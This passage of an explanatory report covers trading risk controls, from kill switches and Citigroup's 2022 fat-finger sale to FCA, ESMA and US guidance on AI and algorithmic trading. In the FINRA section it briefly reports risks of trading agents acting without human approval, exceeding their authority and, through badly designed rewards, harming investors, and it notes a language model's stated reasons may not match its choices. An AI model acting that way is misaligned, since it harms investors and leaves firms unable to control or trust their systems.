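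Real-time alerts flag patterns across many orders, such as a strategy that keeps hitting its soft blocks or trades far more than usual. They can catch problems that checks on single orders miss, but they help only if the right person sees them and has the authority to act. Knight's systems sent 97 emails before the market opened, but no one acted on them.

The last safeguard is the kill function, which cancels a system's waiting orders and can stop it from sending new ones. It limits further damage but doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose a market-neutral fund wants to buy $50 million of some shares and short $50 million of others. If someone stops the system after the purchases but before the short sales, the fund holds a $50 million bet on a rising market. The kill function may also cancel the automatic exit orders that protect a leveraged position, so the firm needs to decide in advance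 which orders to keep and who will manage the remaining positions. ESMA says a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale in May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, most of these safeguards were used at Citigroup's London trading company. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a timeline.

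1. At 08:48, the team that normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own desks handed over to another desk because of planned leave.
2. At 08:54, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the program used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected to see.
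3. At 08:56, a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion.
4. A second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".
5. At 08:56:40, an execution algorithm began to sell. Within six seconds, 284 alerts had reported orders of more than $25 million each. The desk covering for the absent team didn't escalate them. When share prices fell, it called other desks and checked the news to find out why.
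6. At 09:07, the trader looked at a separate risk system, expecting a long position of $1.075 billion. It showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.
7. At 09:31, a second monitoring team emailed the covering desk about the trade. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at a loss of $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, together fined the company £61.6 million.

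A person's typing error caused this incident, not an AI failure, and the execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. The algorithm limited the damage by spreading the sale over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled. The case is relevant to AI trading because a faulty model or agent could send an equally absurd order, and the same controls would have to stop it.

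According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the pop-up's 711 warnings mixed 646 soft blocks, which needed a decision from the trader, with 65 hard blocks, which did not. One soft block was for baskets over $100 million. Its warning could have revealed the mistake, but because the price feed was missing, the message showed no amount and said only that the value could not be found. The missing feed therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the most useful warning.

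Clearer warnings would have helped, but probably not enough, since the second pop-up showed the correct total. ESMA recommends that a soft block require active input, such as entering the order's details again. If the trader had been required to type the intended value from memory, they would have entered 58 million, and the software could have compared that with 196 billion.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the company did not introduce one in London until 11 days after the incident, with a limit of $4 billion. Such a limit must be high enough to allow the largest legitimate trade, so it catches only extreme mistakes. A basket 50 times the intended size would have been worth $2.9 billion and still passed. To catch errors of that size, the firm still depends on soft blocks, position limits and alerts.

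Two other weaknesses had built up gradually. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that suspends an order from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the setting for more than two years, and it suspended only eight orders on the day. The second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed such gaps.

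### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's August 2025 review shows ordinary practice better than a single accident can. It covered ten proprietary trading firms and drew on their self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, the checks ran on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's systems. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, in phases, and many gave an established algorithm the same scrutiny as a new one before using it in another market. Some tested against past periods of market stress and added new crises to their test data as they happened.

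The weaknesses were mostly in testing and oversight. At some firms, simulation tests were too simple or covered too few market scenarios. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's tests, and some had a poor understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. Some compliance teams had limited technical knowledge, which made it hard for them to challenge the traders. In some cases, nobody had recorded who was responsible for the pre-trade controls.

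This combination makes sense because a firm can check the size of an order without understanding the model behind it, but must understand the model to judge whether it will behave sensibly in a crash. The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, and ten firms are too few to describe a whole industry. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, finding adequate controls at all of them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all firms having inadequate ones. The review also covered algorithmic trading in general, not AI specifically.

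### ESMA on AI signals and two lines of monitoring

ESMA's February 2026 briefing deals with AI more directly. It followed a review of pre-trade controls across the EU, which national regulators began after Citigroup's sale set off the crash in Nordic share prices. Most firms had such controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

The EU rules on algorithmic trading don't mention AI. ESMA notes that some firms now use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without a person in between. When firms set their limits, they should therefore consider the full range of signals the model could produce, and whether the same input always gives the same signal.

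A backtest shows only the signals that a model produced from past data. A firm can calculate the largest possible order from a linear model with capped inputs, but not from a language model that sets its own position size. If the language model's largest order in a three-year backtest was $2 million, its next could still be $20 million. The firm therefore has to base the order limit on what it can afford to lose and what the market can absorb, rather than on what the model did in testing.

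Firms must also monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time, with the trader responsible for the algorithm as the first line of defence and an independent risk function as the second. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, nor the IT department, which lacks the power and procedures to challenge a trader. Citigroup had several monitoring teams on paper, but the trader who made the mistake was the one who found it.

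Firms should also count how often each control triggers, to help them spot useless warnings. If traders override a soft block 500 times in a row without any harm, its threshold is probably too low, and the traders are learning to ignore the block.

The briefing is guidance and doesn't bind firms. AI used for algorithmic trading is also outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category for now, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. A firm's existing duties still apply. Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of its algorithms, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to explain how AI affects trading decisions. This is hard with a large neural network or a rented language model, and the FCA found some compliance teams struggling even with conventional algorithms.

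### The rules in the United States

The main US requirement for pre-trade controls is the market access rule, which Knight broke in 2012. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or duplicate earlier orders. The broker must normally manage these controls itself, even when a customer's system generates the orders. The rule applies equally to AI and other software. It protects the broker and the market but does little for a customer whose agent makes bad trades within the limits.

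Banks also have guidance on managing the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that the new version currently excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing rapidly. The guidance covers statistical methods that turn data into estimates, so a bank's XGBoost forecasts would probably fall within it, but an LLM trading agent would not.

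Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't apply to hedge funds or independent trading firms. The bank regulators said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. They had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers are meanwhile left to sort out many questions about agents for themselves.

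FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has looked at agents more closely. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution agents among the types that brokers are beginning to explore. The risks it names include agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority, chains of reasoning that are hard to trace, and badly designed rewards that lead an agent to harm investors. The post creates no new duties. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms think about where to put human oversight and how to track and restrict an agent's actions, but leaves those decisions to the firms.

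The official position is that existing duties are enough. "The supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October 2026, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Over the coming year, SEC examiners plan to check whether firms' use of AI fits their supervisory duties and matches what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. Some politicians doubt this is enough. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a House committee have asked the SEC for its views on agents that trade through retail brokers and on who is accountable for them.

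Technology-neutral rules work well for limits on orders, because an order for $196 billion is wrong whether a person or a program produced it. They are less helpful for validating an agent that can answer the same question differently each time. US firms currently have little guidance on how to do this and are largely free to choose their own methods.

### Whether a person should approve each trade

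The simplest proposal for controlling an AI system is to have a person approve every trade. A person may know something the model doesn't account for. Approval also makes someone accountable and prevents a fault from producing thousands of trades before anyone looks. Randich advised firms to keep people involved where appropriate and to make sure someone is responsible for each AI process.

Whether people can review trades quickly enough depends on the system. DXRG's second fleet of agents made about 210 trades a day, which one person could review in seven hours at two minutes each. At the same pace, reviewing the first fleet's roughly 14,000 trades a day would have taken about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. For strategies that trade within seconds, any human review would be too slow.

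The objection that people can't follow the model's reasoning is harder to answer. A reviewer can't confirm that a combination of 52 factors predicts a rise, and a language model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choice. Automation bias makes careful review even less likely. The trader at Citigroup had two chances to stop a sale thousands of times too large and clicked through both.

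Public studies of how many bad trades human approval prevents seem to be lacking, but a rough calculation shows when approval would be worth its cost. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty, and a reviewer catches half of the faulty orders but also rejects 1% of the sound ones. In 10,000 orders, the reviewer stops five faulty ones and about 100 sound ones. If each sound order would have earned $50, the lost profit is $5,000. At two minutes per order and $100 an hour, the review costs about $33,000. Approval then saves money only if the faulty orders it stops would have cost more than about $7,700 each on average.

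Some faults cost far more than that, but the most expensive ones tend to involve enormous orders, which a hard block stops more reliably than a reviewer and at almost no cost. Reviewing every trade therefore makes most sense for a system that trades rarely and in large amounts. For a busier system, people are more useful when they set the limits and review only unusual orders, such as the first trades after a model update, trades in a new asset or positions near a limit. The reviewer should have a short list of things a person can check, including the size, the direction, the age of the data and any recent news.

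### The cost of stopping a sound model

A risk manager who stops models quickly avoids some losses but also discards good ones. Many firms stop a strategy when its drawdown reaches a fixed limit. This rule is a cumulative-sum alarm with k set to zero, so it has the same trade-off. The table shows the average time to reach various drawdowns at an annual volatility of 10%.

| Drawdown limit | Sound strategy (Sharpe ratio 1.5) | Worthless strategy (Sharpe ratio 0) |
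|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| 15% | 19 years | 2.3 years |

A 5% limit barely distinguishes sound strategies from worthless ones, and would stop most sound ones within a year or so. A 15% limit almost never stops a sound strategy, but it typically lets a worthless one run for more than two years.

Even a careful test produces many mistaken stops if most strategies are sound. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 strategies have lost their edge, and the test correctly flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 80 strategies that have lost their edge and 45 that are sound, so more than a third of the flagged strategies are still good.

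With $100 million invested, a volatility of 10% and a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5, such a strategy earns about $15 million a year above the interest on cash. Suspending it for six months would cost $7.5 million on average, plus the cost of selling the positions and buying them back. Leaving a worthless strategy running loses only its trading costs on average, although it also ties up capital and adds risk. A strategy whose signal has reversed loses more, but the problem shows up in its returns much sooner.

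Reducing a strategy's positions is often better than stopping it. Halving every position halves both the expected profit and the risk, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same apart from the effect of fixed costs, and the firm learns just as quickly whether the strategy works. The firm can restore the full positions if results recover, or stop the strategy if the evidence against it keeps growing.

When a technical fault is suspected, it is usually right to stop trading before investigating. Half an hour without trading would cost the $15 million strategy less than $5,000 in expected profit, while Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The main exceptions are when a system is in the middle of a hedge and when many firms stop at once, as when market makers withdrew in August 2007.

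To avoid abandoning a sound model over a losing streak, a firm can write down before launch which measurements will lead it to halve its positions, which will lead it to stop the system, and who may restart it. The risk manager then needs a reason to depart from the plan, and the firm can later check whether the departures saved money.
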